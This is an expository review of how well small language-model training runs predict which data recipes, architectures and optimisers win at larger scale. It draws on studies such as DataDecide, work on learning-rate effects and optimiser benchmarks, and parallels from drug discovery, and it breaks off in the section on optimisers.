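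A bias can even improve a ranking if it is larger for better options. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) studies how online companies choose a quick metric to replace a slow one. The companies compare the two metrics across past experiments, but they measure both on the same customers, so the metrics share some sampling error and seem to agree more than they should. The usual remedy is to estimate this shared error and subtract it.

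In Provenzano's worked example, one candidate metric has a true score of 1.0 and another has 0.8. Bias adds 1.0 to the better one and 0.4 to the worse one, so the observed scores are 2.0 and 1.2. Subtracting the bias recovers the true scores but shrinks the gap from 0.8 to 0.2, while the noise stays the same. Ranking the two as reliably as before then takes 16 times as many experiments. In a simulation based on 262 real experiments, the uncorrected method put 81.7% of pairs in the right order, compared with 64.3% for the most aggressive correction.

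The advantage depended on the bias being larger for the better metrics. When Provenzano removed the shared error from the simulation, the uncorrected method fell to 60.2%, behind all but one of the corrections. Similarly, small runs that exaggerate the gains of good ideas would make those ideas easier to pick out from the noise, but a researcher would have to show that the exaggeration is larger for better ideas.

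According to *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026), a researcher can train enough small proxy models to get a statistically solid answer, but the answer may not hold for the model that matters, and only larger experiments can show whether it does. The paper gives examples of both outcomes. The Chinese company DeepSeek accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of the compute. But several teams, including DeepSeek's, have found that the scaling law behind such a prediction holds only while the mix of training data stays the same. An accurate prediction for one data mix therefore doesn't show that small runs can rank two datasets, because models trained on each may improve with scale at different rates.

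### Picking the best of many ideas

The formula for v(s) applies when a group can adopt every good idea it finds. Often it can use only one, as with the choice of an optimiser, so it tests n ideas and takes the one with the highest score. Let e(n) be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one draw, about 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The winner's score is on average e(n) standard deviations above the mean, and each standard deviation of score predicts ρ(s) standard deviations of frontier gain. The winner is therefore better than an average idea by

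expected gain = ω × ρ(s) × e(n).

A score can overstate the value of the options it is used to select. Provenzano found that using the same customers to choose each option and measure its payoff more than doubled the uncorrected method's apparent reward, from 0.249 to 0.562.

With a fixed budget, n = B/s, so making each run 1% larger means testing about 1% fewer ideas. The group should keep making runs larger as long as ρ rises by a larger percentage than e(n) falls. For large n, e(n) is roughly √(2 ln n), so testing 1% fewer ideas reduces it by about 1/(2 ln n) per cent. With 100 ideas, this approximation gives 0.11%, a little below the true figure of about 0.14%. With 10 ideas, the true figure is about 0.33%. When a group is already testing hundreds of ideas, even a slight rise in ρ justifies larger runs.

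The table shows this calculation for a budget of 10,000 units, with gains in multiples of ω. Both sets of validities are invented. Very small runs are poor guides in the first set and fairly good ones in the second.

| Size of each run | Ideas tested | e(n) | Validity, poor small runs | Expected gain | Validity, good small runs | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.3 | 1.16 | 0.6 | 2.31 |
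| 10 | 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.5 | 1.62 | 0.68 | 2.20 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.51 | 0.7 | 1.76 | 0.75 | 1.88 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.54 | 0.85 | 1.31 | 0.85 | 1.31 |

In the first case, runs of size 100 are best. Going from size 10 to size 100 raises validity by 40% and lowers e(n) by 23%, which is worth it. Going from size 100 to size 1,000 raises validity by another 21% but lowers e(n) by 39%. In the second case, validity rises so slowly with size that the smallest runs are best. To choose a run size, the group therefore needs to know how steeply validity rises with size, not only that small runs sometimes mislead.

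If transfer error reduced validity by the same proportion at every size, every gain would shrink by that proportion and the best size wouldn't change. But when a group can adopt every good idea and the average idea is harmful, the same loss of validity makes larger tests worthwhile, because a result has to be strong enough to justify changing the recipe at all.

The gains in the table are relative to an average idea. If the average idea is one ω worse than the current recipe, each gain over the recipe is 1 less than the table shows. In the first case, the smallest runs then improve on the recipe by only 0.16, and runs of size 100 by 0.76.

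A larger budget favours larger runs. With a million units and the first set of validities, runs of size 1,000 overtake runs of size 100, by 2.76 to 2.70. The group can then test 1,000 ideas even at the largest size, and testing 10,000 instead would raise e(n) by only 19%.

All of this assumes a bell curve. Fat tails favour smaller runs here too, provided that those runs can still recognise the exceptional ideas.

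### The precedent in drug discovery

The closest precedent is in drug discovery, where researchers use cheap tests to choose among huge numbers of candidates before expensive trials in people. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) asked why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though the tools became far more powerful. For example, new methods in the 1980s and 1990s let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules in a year.

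Scannell and Bosley modeled a drug candidate's test score and its true usefulness in patients as jointly normal with correlation ρ. A company keeps the candidates that score above a threshold, and it can set the threshold higher if its test can screen more candidates. They calculated what share of the kept candidates would be good when one candidate in 100 is good and when one in 100,000 is. Over much of the range, raising ρ by 0.1 increased that share more than screening ten times as many candidates did, and sometimes it could offset a hundredfold difference in the number screened. When ρ was very low, screening more candidates increased the share by almost nothing.

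Adding more filters doesn't easily make up for weak ones. Scannell and Bosley modelled filters that each pass the top tenth of candidates, when one candidate in ten is good. With one filter at a correlation of 0.9, a company screens 14 candidates for each good one it finds. With two filters at 0.7, it screens 33, and with three at 0.6, 70. The single strong filter also leaves a higher share of good candidates among those that pass.

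The best-of-n formula gives a similar trade-off only when the number of candidates is very large. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the expected gain by 20%, about as much as going from 100,000 candidates to 10 million. For a group with 100 ideas, going to 1,000 increases the gain by 29%, more than that improvement in validity does. The "hundredfold" result therefore fits drug screening better than a research group that trains a few hundred models. It could become relevant to machine learning if automated researchers raise the number of ideas into the hundreds of thousands.

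The history of drug discovery offers some support for this. *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, compares two periods in the search for antibacterial drugs. In the 1930s, researchers tested a few hundred compounds in living animals. Around 2000, companies tested about 10 million against isolated molecular targets, with less success. By the best-of-n formula, a fall in validity of a little under half would be enough to cancel the advantage of the extra compounds. But many other things changed between the 1930s and 2000, and nobody measured the validity of either method. Scannell and Bosley also present falling validity as a hypothesis about the wider decline in drug discovery's productivity. They suggest that the best tests led to good drugs and so became unnecessary, which left researchers with the diseases for which they had only poor tests.

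Scannell and Bosley also simulated something close to transfer error. Some of their tests respond strongly to a feature of the candidate that has no bearing on patients, and they do so consistently, so they look excellent when repeated. A second test that agrees closely with the first but poorly with results in patients can even lower the share of good candidates. Several benchmarks scored on the same small model may agree for a similar reason, so their agreement is weak evidence that a result will carry over.

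In drug discovery, a test can be made better without being made slower. The trade-off is tighter in training experiments, because s determines both how many ideas a group can test and how well each test predicts. Validity is hard to measure in both fields. Scannell and colleagues note that distinguishing a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 takes a sample in the hundreds. Drug companies also give patients only the candidates that passed earlier tests, so they never learn how the rejected ones would have done. AI developers have the same problem if they never try an idea in a large model after it failed in a small one.

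### Turning decision accuracy into validity

Studies that compare small training runs with large ones often report decision accuracy instead: the share of pairs of options for which the small run picks the one that wins at the target scale. If small-run results and target-scale gains follow a joint normal distribution, decision accuracy p and validity are related by

p = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, or ρ = sin(π(p − 1/2)).

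Tripuraneni and colleagues give the equivalent formula for the chance that a quick metric and a long-term outcome move in the same direction, but they have to assume that both average zero. Comparing two ideas drawn at random from the same pool doesn't require that assumption, because subtracting one result from the other cancels the averages.

An accuracy of 50% is no better than chance and corresponds to a validity of 0. An accuracy of 60% corresponds to a validity of 0.31, 70% to 0.59, 80% to 0.81 and 90% to 0.95. In the earlier example, ten repeats of a small run raise validity from 0.45 to 0.49, and therefore accuracy from 65% to 66%. Proxies with lower validity can still be useful. The best combined metric that Tripuraneni and colleagues built from 307 real A/B tests had a validity of 0.30, so it would predict the direction correctly about 60% of the time.

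The conversion fails if the pairs aren't typical. Options that differ greatly are easy to rank, so a study that compares good data with bad data will find high accuracy even if its small runs can't separate two good datasets. Noise in the large runs lowers the measured accuracy, because the study may record the wrong option as the winner. If the large runs have a reliability of 0.8, even a small run that predicted the true gains perfectly would agree with the large runs on only 85% of pairs.

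## How often do small runs pick the option that wins at larger scale?

Small runs pick the winning set of training data for a billion-parameter model about four times in five. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) provide the fullest evidence in *DataDecide*. They trained the larger model on every set, including those that did poorly in small runs. Developers can rarely afford to do this.

The team compared 25 data recipes. Some were public collections of web text, such as C4 and FineWeb. Others were variants that left out computer code or Reddit posts, mixed two collections, or kept only the documents that a quality filter scored highest. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each recipe with three random seeds (which set the starting parameters and the data order). That makes 1,050 models, but runs with the second and third seeds stopped early for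 models below a billion parameters. Full runs used 100 tokens per parameter. The project took about 820,000 H100 GPU-hours, seven times what Hugging Face used on ablations for SmolLM3.

Each recipe's true quality was defined as its average score at a billion parameters, over three seeds and ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The 25 recipes form 300 pairs. Scores from models with 150 million parameters, which take about 2% of the compute of the billion-parameter models, ranked about 80% of the pairs correctly. If scores follow a bell curve, that accuracy implies a validity (the correlation between small-run score and true quality) of 0.81. A group that adopts the recipe with the best small-run score would then get, on average, 81% of the gain it would get from knowing the best recipe.

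Some of the errors come from noise in the large runs. For some recipes, scores from repeats of the same billion-parameter run had a standard deviation of up to two percentage points on most benchmarks, and averaging over three seeds removes only part of that noise. When a developer compares two refined versions of its best recipe, small runs will probably pick the better one less than 80% of the time.

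Decision accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of correctly ranked pairs. A large model stopped partway through training predicted the winners as well as a smaller model trained to completion with the same compute.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws. In these methods, a researcher trains each recipe at several model sizes, fits a curve to the results and extrapolates it to a billion parameters. Unlike a ranking at a single size, this can predict crossovers, where a recipe that does worse in small models does better in large ones. But none of the methods beat the single-size ranking for the same compute. The fitted curves often crossed, but it was hard to tell real crossovers from noise. Extrapolation magnifies small errors in each point, which may have cancelled the benefit of spotting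 real crossovers.

### The choice of measure

Results varied widely across the ten benchmarks in the average. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, small runs could predict the ranking with five orders of magnitude less compute than the target. On HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a passage), SocialIQA (questions about social situations) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), decision accuracy stayed flat until compute passed a threshold, then began to rise. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were close to useless unless they came from a partly trained copy of the target itself.

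Small runs can mislead partly because accuracy misses some of what a model has learned. Suppose one small model gives the correct answer a probability of 10% and another gives it 20%, but both prefer a wrong answer. Both score zero, even though the second has learned more. When Magnusson and colleagues ranked small models by the probability of the correct answer, they could predict which option would be more accurate at a billion parameters for more than 80% of pairs, using 0.01% of the larger model's compute. This worked on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC, HellaSwag and two tests of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP.

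Within a factor of ten of the target compute, plain accuracy tended to overtake the probability scores, some of which got worse. Tripuraneni and colleagues found the same pattern in business metrics.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested a similar measure, bits per byte, on the same 25 recipes. It is lower when a model gives the correct answer a higher probability, and is adjusted for the answer's length. The table gives the share of recipe pairs that 150-million-parameter models ranked correctly.

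| Benchmark | Usual score | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | 93% | 93% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 74% | 95% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74% | 96% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 73% | 73% |
| SQuAD (questions about a text) | 60% | 62% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 55% | 80% |
| Minerva MATH (competition problems) | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 46% | 77% |

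The right-hand column overstates how well small runs predict problem-solving at larger scale, because Heineman and colleagues used the same probability measure at both sizes. The 90% figure for Minerva MATH is how often small models predict which large model will assign higher probability to correct solutions, and that model may not solve more problems. Magnusson and colleagues tested both kinds of prediction. For programming, the small models' probability scores predicted how many tasks the large models would solve. For two mathematics benchmarks, the accuracy of these predictions stayed near chance, and it rose above 80% only when the team judged the large models by probability as well.

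Decision accuracy tends to be higher on benchmarks with a higher ratio of signal to noise. Heineman and colleagues defined signal as the gap between the best and worst models, and noise as how much one model's score varied over its last few checkpoints (saved copies from late in training). Neither predicted decision accuracy well alone, but their ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with it. Shortening a benchmark can therefore improve it, and using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the best ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points.

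Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) studied the same recipes in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They had small models read worked solutions written by a much larger model, then computed 80 statistics on how well each small model predicted the next token. The best statistic was how often the token was among the model's top five guesses, with common tokens given more weight. It ranked over 85% of pairs correctly with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute, while benchmark accuracy needed more than a tenth to do as well. The team picked this statistic after seeing how all 80 performed, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new recipes.

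A better measure changes how a group should divide its compute budget. Testing 25 recipes at 150 million parameters takes a little over half the compute of one target run. The same amount would cover about 5,600 runs that each use 0.01% of the target run's compute. As an illustration, if both sizes had a validity of 0.81 and the group had 5,600 equally promising recipes, the best-of-n formula would put the winner of the smaller runs 3.0ω above an average recipe, compared with 1.6ω for the winner of the 25 larger runs.

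### How the learning rate can reverse a ranking

Magnusson and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, by a formula that did not depend on the recipe. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) object in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that developers tune the final run to its data, so the goal is to find the recipe that wins when each has its own best settings. In one of their tests, a 125-million-parameter model did better when trained on the public dataset DCLM than on a version with stricter removal of duplicates, but a slightly higher learning rate reversed the order.

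They completed more than 20,000 training runs on 23 recipes, with target models of up to a billion parameters that they tuned separately for each recipe. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between the recipes' results on small and large models was below 0.75. At learning rates below 0.0001, it was above 0.92 for all three types of small model they tried.

If scores follow a bell curve, those rank correlations correspond to about 78% and 88% of pairs being ranked in the same order. The result Wang and colleagues call poor is therefore close to the one Magnusson and colleagues call a strong baseline. But these correlations are averages, and on many individual kinds of text the standard learning rate gave values near zero or negative. A team that kept only the top few recipes could end up with a validation loss (prediction error on text held back from training) more than 0.25 higher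 than necessary.

The explanation starts from a single update. If λ is the learning rate, the update changes the validation loss by approximately

−λa + λ²b.

Here a is the dot product of the training and validation loss gradients. It measures how well the direction in which the training data moves the parameters agrees with the direction that would most reduce the validation loss. The term b is ½gᵀHg, where g is the training gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss. It captures the curvature of the loss surface, which can make a large step overshoot.

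Suppose recipe A has a = 1.0 and b = 4, and recipe B has a = 0.9 and b = 2. A reduces the loss more at a learning rate of 0.01 (0.0096 against 0.0088 for B), but B reduces it more at 0.1 (0.07 against 0.06 for A). The order changes at 0.05, where A's extra curvature cancels the gain from its better direction.

With a tiny learning rate, only *a* matters. It reflects how similar the training text is to the validation text for the network, and ranking recipes by it tends to give the same order in different models. Wang and colleagues also found that a recipe's loss at a tiny learning rate closely tracked the best loss it could reach in the same model after tuning. They proved that the ranking carries over for random-feature models, a simplified kind of network, if the network is wide enough, but the evidence for real language models is experimental.

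In practice they recommend learning rates of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, which are 10 to 100 times lower than normal. This takes no extra compute, so it raises ρ without raising s. The resulting small models perform poorly, but the researcher only needs to rank them. The method probably works better for choosing data than for other choices, since a new optimiser has to be tested at the learning rates people will use. The experiments also cover only training that goes through the data once, while developers who are short of good text often repeat it.

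### Predicting reasoning

Mathematics and other multi-step problems are harder to study with small models, which often can't solve any of them. König and colleagues point out that a proxy can't exhibit an ability that appears only in models above its size. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) show that a one-billion-parameter model's score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, drifted down as the model trained on more data, while larger models trained on the same data improved.

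The proposed remedy, rBridge, scores how well the small model predicts a correct line of reasoning. A frontier model first writes out a solution, and the researcher then records the probability the small model assigns to each token. Tokens to which the frontier model assigned high probability count for more, which is meant to emphasise the steps of the argument over the formatting.

On the DataDecide recipes, rBridge used models of under 100 million parameters to predict which of two recipes would do better at 1.2 billion, and it was right for 80.8% of pairs. Other measures needed between 100 and 733 times as much compute to match it. However, the 80.8% is an average over only two benchmarks, ARC Challenge (a harder set of science questions) and CommonsenseQA. Koh and colleagues left out MATH500 at this scale because scores on it were too noisy even for the 1.2-billion-parameter target.

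The rBridge comparison of a one-billion-parameter model with models of 13 and 32 billion did include difficult mathematics. Across six benchmarks, curves fitted to the small model's rBridge scores explained on average 87% of the variation in the 13-billion model's results and 83% in the 32-billion model's. With the small model's ordinary benchmark scores, the figures were 30% and 31%. But all the models trained on one dataset, and the points on each curve are successive stages of training, from 250 billion to 3.75 trillion tokens. Small and large models both tend to improve as they train, so a good fit shows that rBridge scores track progress during training, but it is only weak evidence that the scores can be used to choose between recipes.

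The team's only test of that choice with a larger target model compared two datasets at seven billion parameters. rBridge picked the better dataset on all five benchmarks, including MATH500, where the ranking was the reverse of the other four. The result is encouraging but covers only one pair of datasets.

Patel and colleagues found that rBridge did badly at a different task, ranking 18 finished models from several developers on six hard reasoning benchmarks. Its rank correlation averaged 0.33, compared with 0.81 for a combination of their own statistics. They knew of no equivalent of DataDecide for reasoning, so nobody can yet give a decision accuracy for choosing data to improve reasoning.

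### Evidence from larger targets

A few studies have used targets above a billion parameters, usually with far fewer options. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared ten ways of selecting web text for a seven-billion-parameter model. Scores from models with 400 million parameters, which used about 1/300 of the target's compute, had a correlation of 0.838 with the target's scores. The correlation was 0.956 at one billion parameters (1/49 of the compute) and 0.982 at three billion (about a fifth). If the scores follow a bell curve, about 82%, 91% and 94% of pairs would rank in the same order at the small size as at the target size. With only ten methods, the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.96.

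Rankings also carry over fairly well for models that work with images and text. *DataComp* (2023) compared filters for image-caption pairs and found rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 between rankings at different sizes. *HoneyBee* (2025) reports a strong correlation between the results of three- and eight-billion-parameter models that answer questions about images.

*From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested seven recipes for fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training that follows the main one, on models with 1.5 billion and seven billion parameters. The published ranks imply that 17 or 18 of the 21 pairs of recipes kept their order. The gaps between recipes changed much more. One recipe was 5.7 points behind the larger model's winner when both were tested on the smaller model, but only 0.2 points behind on the larger one.

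Developers also use small runs to decide how much of each kind of data to include. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) found that rankings of data mixtures from models with 30 million parameters had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with those from a billion-parameter target model, for about a thousandth of the compute. They used models of the smaller size to choose the data mix for Olmo 3, which has versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters. But at a billion parameters, a mixture closer to the natural proportions of the data did better than the one the small runs predicted to be best, probably because searching for an exact optimum selects partly for errors in the small runs.

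Tests against full-size production models are rarer, but Meta has published one. *Predictable Scaling* (Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that rank items in social media feeds, and tried changes to their architecture, input features and data. For 14 changes to one model, the rank correlation between scaled-down and full-size runs was 0.755. Six of the changes had effects larger than the noise between identical full-size runs, and the small runs ranked those six correctly. Any two changes that the small runs put in the wrong order therefore included at least one whose effect was too small to measure reliably.

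The small runs were still fairly large, however, using 12% to 21% of the full runs' compute. On a second model, which needs about 35 times as much computation per prediction, the raw rank correlations for seven changes were lower, at 0.61 to 0.71. Extrapolating the small runs' learning curves brought the correlations to 0.71.

### The step to frontier scale

No public study has ranked competing data recipes at frontier scale. The largest runs in DataDecide used about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, each of those runs took about 500 GPU-hours, while training GPT-4.5 took at least 86 million. Companies that train frontier models may have better evidence in their own records.

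The best way to filter training data can change with compute. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) scored web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% or all of them. The strictest filter was best at 10²⁰ FLOP, but looser filters overtook it as compute increased, and by 10²³ FLOP keeping 30% was best. This is probably because large models can learn from varied, messy text that only hinders small ones. The DataDecide targets are near the bottom of this compute range, so its 80% figure is weak evidence about reversals at higher compute.

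Researchers disagree about how general this pattern is. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) ran similar experiments with a common type of quality filter and found no clear trend after allowing for noise. It suggests that the other study found a trend because it relied on extrapolation. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), however, found that using no filter works best when compute is plentiful and data is scarce.

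The first study estimates that the best share of documents to keep grows as the fourth root of compute. If that held, the share would reach 100% between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, which is close to frontier scale. A developer who copied the winning filter from its small runs would then discard text that its largest model could use.

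## Can improvements that matter only at large scale be found in small runs?

Like data filters, changes to a model's architecture, optimiser or training method can become more or less valuable as compute grows. A single small run can't show this, but runs at two or more sizes sometimes can. In hindsight, tiny models were enough to show that the transformer's advantage would grow. But two careful teams that studied optimisers at almost the same model sizes found different trends.

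### Gains that hold, grow or shrink

Researchers often express the benefit of a change as a compute-equivalent gain. If the old recipe needs compute c to reach some loss and the new recipe needs c/g, the gain is g. A gain of 2 means the new recipe needs half the compute, and a gain below 1 means the change does harm. As compute increases, the gain can stay the same, grow, or shrink, perhaps to below 1.

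Suppose, for illustration, that neither of two recipes can get its loss below 1.7. With c in units of 10¹⁸ FLOP, their scaling laws are

current recipe: loss = 1.7 + 1.6 × c^(−0.10)

new recipe: loss = 1.7 + 1.754 × c^(−0.12)

The new recipe starts out worse but improves faster. The curves cross at 10²⁰ FLOP, a little over a third of the compute of a standard SmolLM3 ablation.

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss, current recipe | Loss, new recipe | Compute-equivalent gain |
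|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.300 | 3.454 | 0.46 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.971 | 3.031 | 0.68 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.710 | 2.710 | 1.0 |
| 10²² | 2.337 | 2.281 | 2.2 |
| 10²⁴ | 2.102 | 2.034 | 4.6 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.954 | 1.892 | 10 |

The gain in the last column is the value of g at which the new recipe's loss at c/g equals the current recipe's loss at c. Solving for it gives g = (c/100)^(1/6), where the power 1/6 is 1 − 0.10/0.12. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.5. If the two exponents were equal, the power would be zero and the gain would be the same at every size. Swapping the recipes in the table gives an example of a gain that shrinks with scale. A team that already uses the steeper recipe and tests the other one would see compute needs halve at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but at frontier scale the change would make training take about ten times as much compute.

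A researcher who tested the new recipe at 10¹⁸ or 10¹⁹ FLOP would reject it under Hugging Face's rule that a change can be ruled out if it hurts a small model. A researcher who ran both sizes would see the gain rise from 0.46 to 0.68 and might guess that it would pass 1. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) points out, for a choice about data, that a ranking reverses when the option that is behind improves by more than its deficit as the model grows. Measuring the small model more precisely gives a better estimate of the deficit but not of the improvement.

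A narrowing gap in loss doesn't show that a change is catching up. Loss curves flatten as compute grows, so the gap narrows even for a change that will never catch up. Between the first two rows, the gap narrows from 0.154 to 0.060. With a constant gain of 0.46, it would still narrow, from 0.128 to 0.101, and keep shrinking towards zero. Converting losses into compute shows whether the change is catching up.

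Noise distorts a trend more than it distorts a single comparison. Suppose the researcher knows the shape of the curves and the floor of 1.7, but has only the four losses at the two smallest sizes. If each loss has a typical error of 0.005, the estimated crossing point is typically wrong by a factor of nearly two, and this rises to a factor of about ten if the error is 0.02.

Differences between real architectures can be smaller than that. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports fitted losses for several architectures at three compute budgets. Operator-1 and Loop-2 have the same loss to three decimal places at each of the two smaller budgets, and Loop-2's is 0.007 lower at the largest. Loop-2's advantage could keep growing with compute, but one difference of that size is weak evidence that it will.

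### Did the biggest advances need large runs?

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI, distinguishes compute-independent advances, which help at small scale and keep helping as models grow, from compute-dependent ones, which do little, or even harm, until compute is high. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago combined three compute-independent advances in a small model: LayerNorm (a type of normalisation layer), RoPE (a way of encoding the positions of tokens) and FlashAttention (a faster way to compute attention, the step in which a transformer relates each token to others, on GPUs). Together they gave a gain of about 3.5x. Josephson credits the transformer itself with a gain of 10x to 50x at large scale, and estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain. If so, a group limited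 to small runs would miss most of the gains from algorithmic advances.

The experiments behind the post are weaker support than the headline suggests. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) gives results for two sizes of model. It also tests two changes to attention that it calls compute-dependent: multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing stored values between parts of the attention step, and sparse attention, which connects each token to only some of the earlier ones.

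| Change | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| RoPE | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The supposedly compute-independent changes lost much of their benefit when the model roughly doubled in size. The other two changes went from harmful to nearly neutral, as the theory predicts, but neither showed a benefit. The runs also lasted only 50,000 steps, while the full-size version of the model takes about 600,000 to converge. Some of the numbers conflict. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418 and the baseline 3.542, which is a gain above 1 by the team's own definition, but the reported gain is 0.96.

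Critics of the argument reply that the transformer, mixture of experts (in which only part of the network handles each token) and multi-query attention all first appeared in runs of around 10¹⁹ FLOP. A run of that size takes about seven hours on one H100 and uses roughly a ten-millionth of the compute of a frontier run. The gains may have grown since then, but a researcher choosing what to pursue needs a small run to reveal the trend, even if the gain is still small.

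The figures that Sanderson and colleagues give for the transformer support the critics. Their estimate of a 20- to 50-fold gain comes from the translation experiments in the original 2017 paper. The smaller transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and did at least as well as the best earlier model, which used 7.7 × 10¹⁹, or 23 times as much. The larger one used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and did about as well as a group of models that used 1.2 × 10²¹, or 52 times as much. So the evidence for this "large-scale" gain comes from transformers trained with less than a tenth of the compute of a SmolLM3 ablation.

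Multi-query attention also supports them, but for a different reason. It is meant to reduce the time and memory a trained model needs to generate text, and in the 2019 paper that introduced it, it already cut the time per token from 46 microseconds to 3.8. Anyone could calculate from the design how much memory it would save in a larger model. The Chicago experiments measured its effect on training, where little benefit was expected.

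Mixture of experts is a harder case. It worked in fairly small models in 2017, but Sanderson and colleagues argue that it helps most above 10²³ FLOP, where developers can spread the experts over a lot of hardware. They didn't test this claim. An early small run could show that the idea was promising without showing which version would work best in a huge model.

Josephson also discusses researcher Tom Davidson's objection that developers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson answers that leading companies' "small" experiments may use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which concedes much of Davidson's point. A hundred H100s running for a day provide about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and at that scale the new recipe in the illustration would already have a gain of 1.8. Such an experiment takes far more compute than most academic groups have, but only a tiny fraction of what a frontier run uses.

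The three advances are also unusually large. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that frontier companies often find gains of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and only occasionally 10x. So small runs could be good at finding an advance as large as the transformer but bad at picking out the many changes worth 20%.

### A trend that tiny models revealed, and one they got wrong

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether the transformer's gain grows with scale by comparing transformers with LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time and were standard before 2017. Their transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and their LSTMs had between 1.6 million and 20.5 million. They tuned the learning rate for both and fitted a power law to each.

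The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to the compute levels of 2017 gives a gain of about 77-fold. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the figure used for 2023, even a transformer with a poor balance of parameters and data would have a gain of about 350-fold.

They also reversed four improvements in a modern transformer, those to its activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Its loss fell at almost the same rate as before, so the improvements' combined gain should hold at all sizes. The gains from much the same changes nearly halved in the Chicago experiments, but that finding came from two short runs. This one comes from fitted curves, so it is probably the better guide.

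This is the best evidence for the critics' reply, since models with fewer than 30 million parameters were enough to show that the gain grows with scale. But Gundlach and colleagues already knew which architecture had won. They also extrapolated a long way, and a small error in the LSTM's exponent would change the large multipliers considerably. Few people have worked on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the benefit of an idea like this may look modest in small runs, and that some ideas might do harm in small runs and help only in large ones.

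Small runs can also give the wrong trend. In an influential 2020 paper on scaling laws, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use extra compute mainly for bigger models, with relatively little extra data. Their law agreed with its 2022 replacement over the range they had tested, but the two diverged beyond that range. Later researchers attributed the error to the small size of the models, to leaving the parameters that represent individual tokens out of the parameter count, and to using the same warm-up period for every run. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that following the older law at 2023 scale would have required 3.7 times as much compute.

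Gains measured one at a time can also overlap. The separate gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured in small models multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but combining the changes gave a 7.9-fold improvement. A group that multiplies the gains from its ablations may therefore greatly overestimate the gain from the final recipe, even when every result is accurate.

### Do better optimisers stop being better?

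New optimisers are the best-studied example of a gain that seems to shrink. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW, the usual choice for language models, with ten alternatives. They trained models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters on one to eight times the standard 20 tokens per parameter. At the smaller sizes they tuned one hyperparameter at a time until no change helped, then used the results to predict good settings for the largest models.

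Wen and colleagues found that no alternative optimiser was more than about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, although many papers had claimed to double its speed. Raising the learning rate in a widely copied recipe could make AdamW itself up to twice as fast. The best alternatives, such as Muon and Soap, treat each layer's parameters as a matrix instead of adjusting every number separately. Their speedup over AdamW fell from 1.3 or 1.4 times in the smallest models to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicts that the ranking would reverse at seven billion parameters, with Muon slightly worse than AdamW, but Wen and colleagues did not train a model that large.

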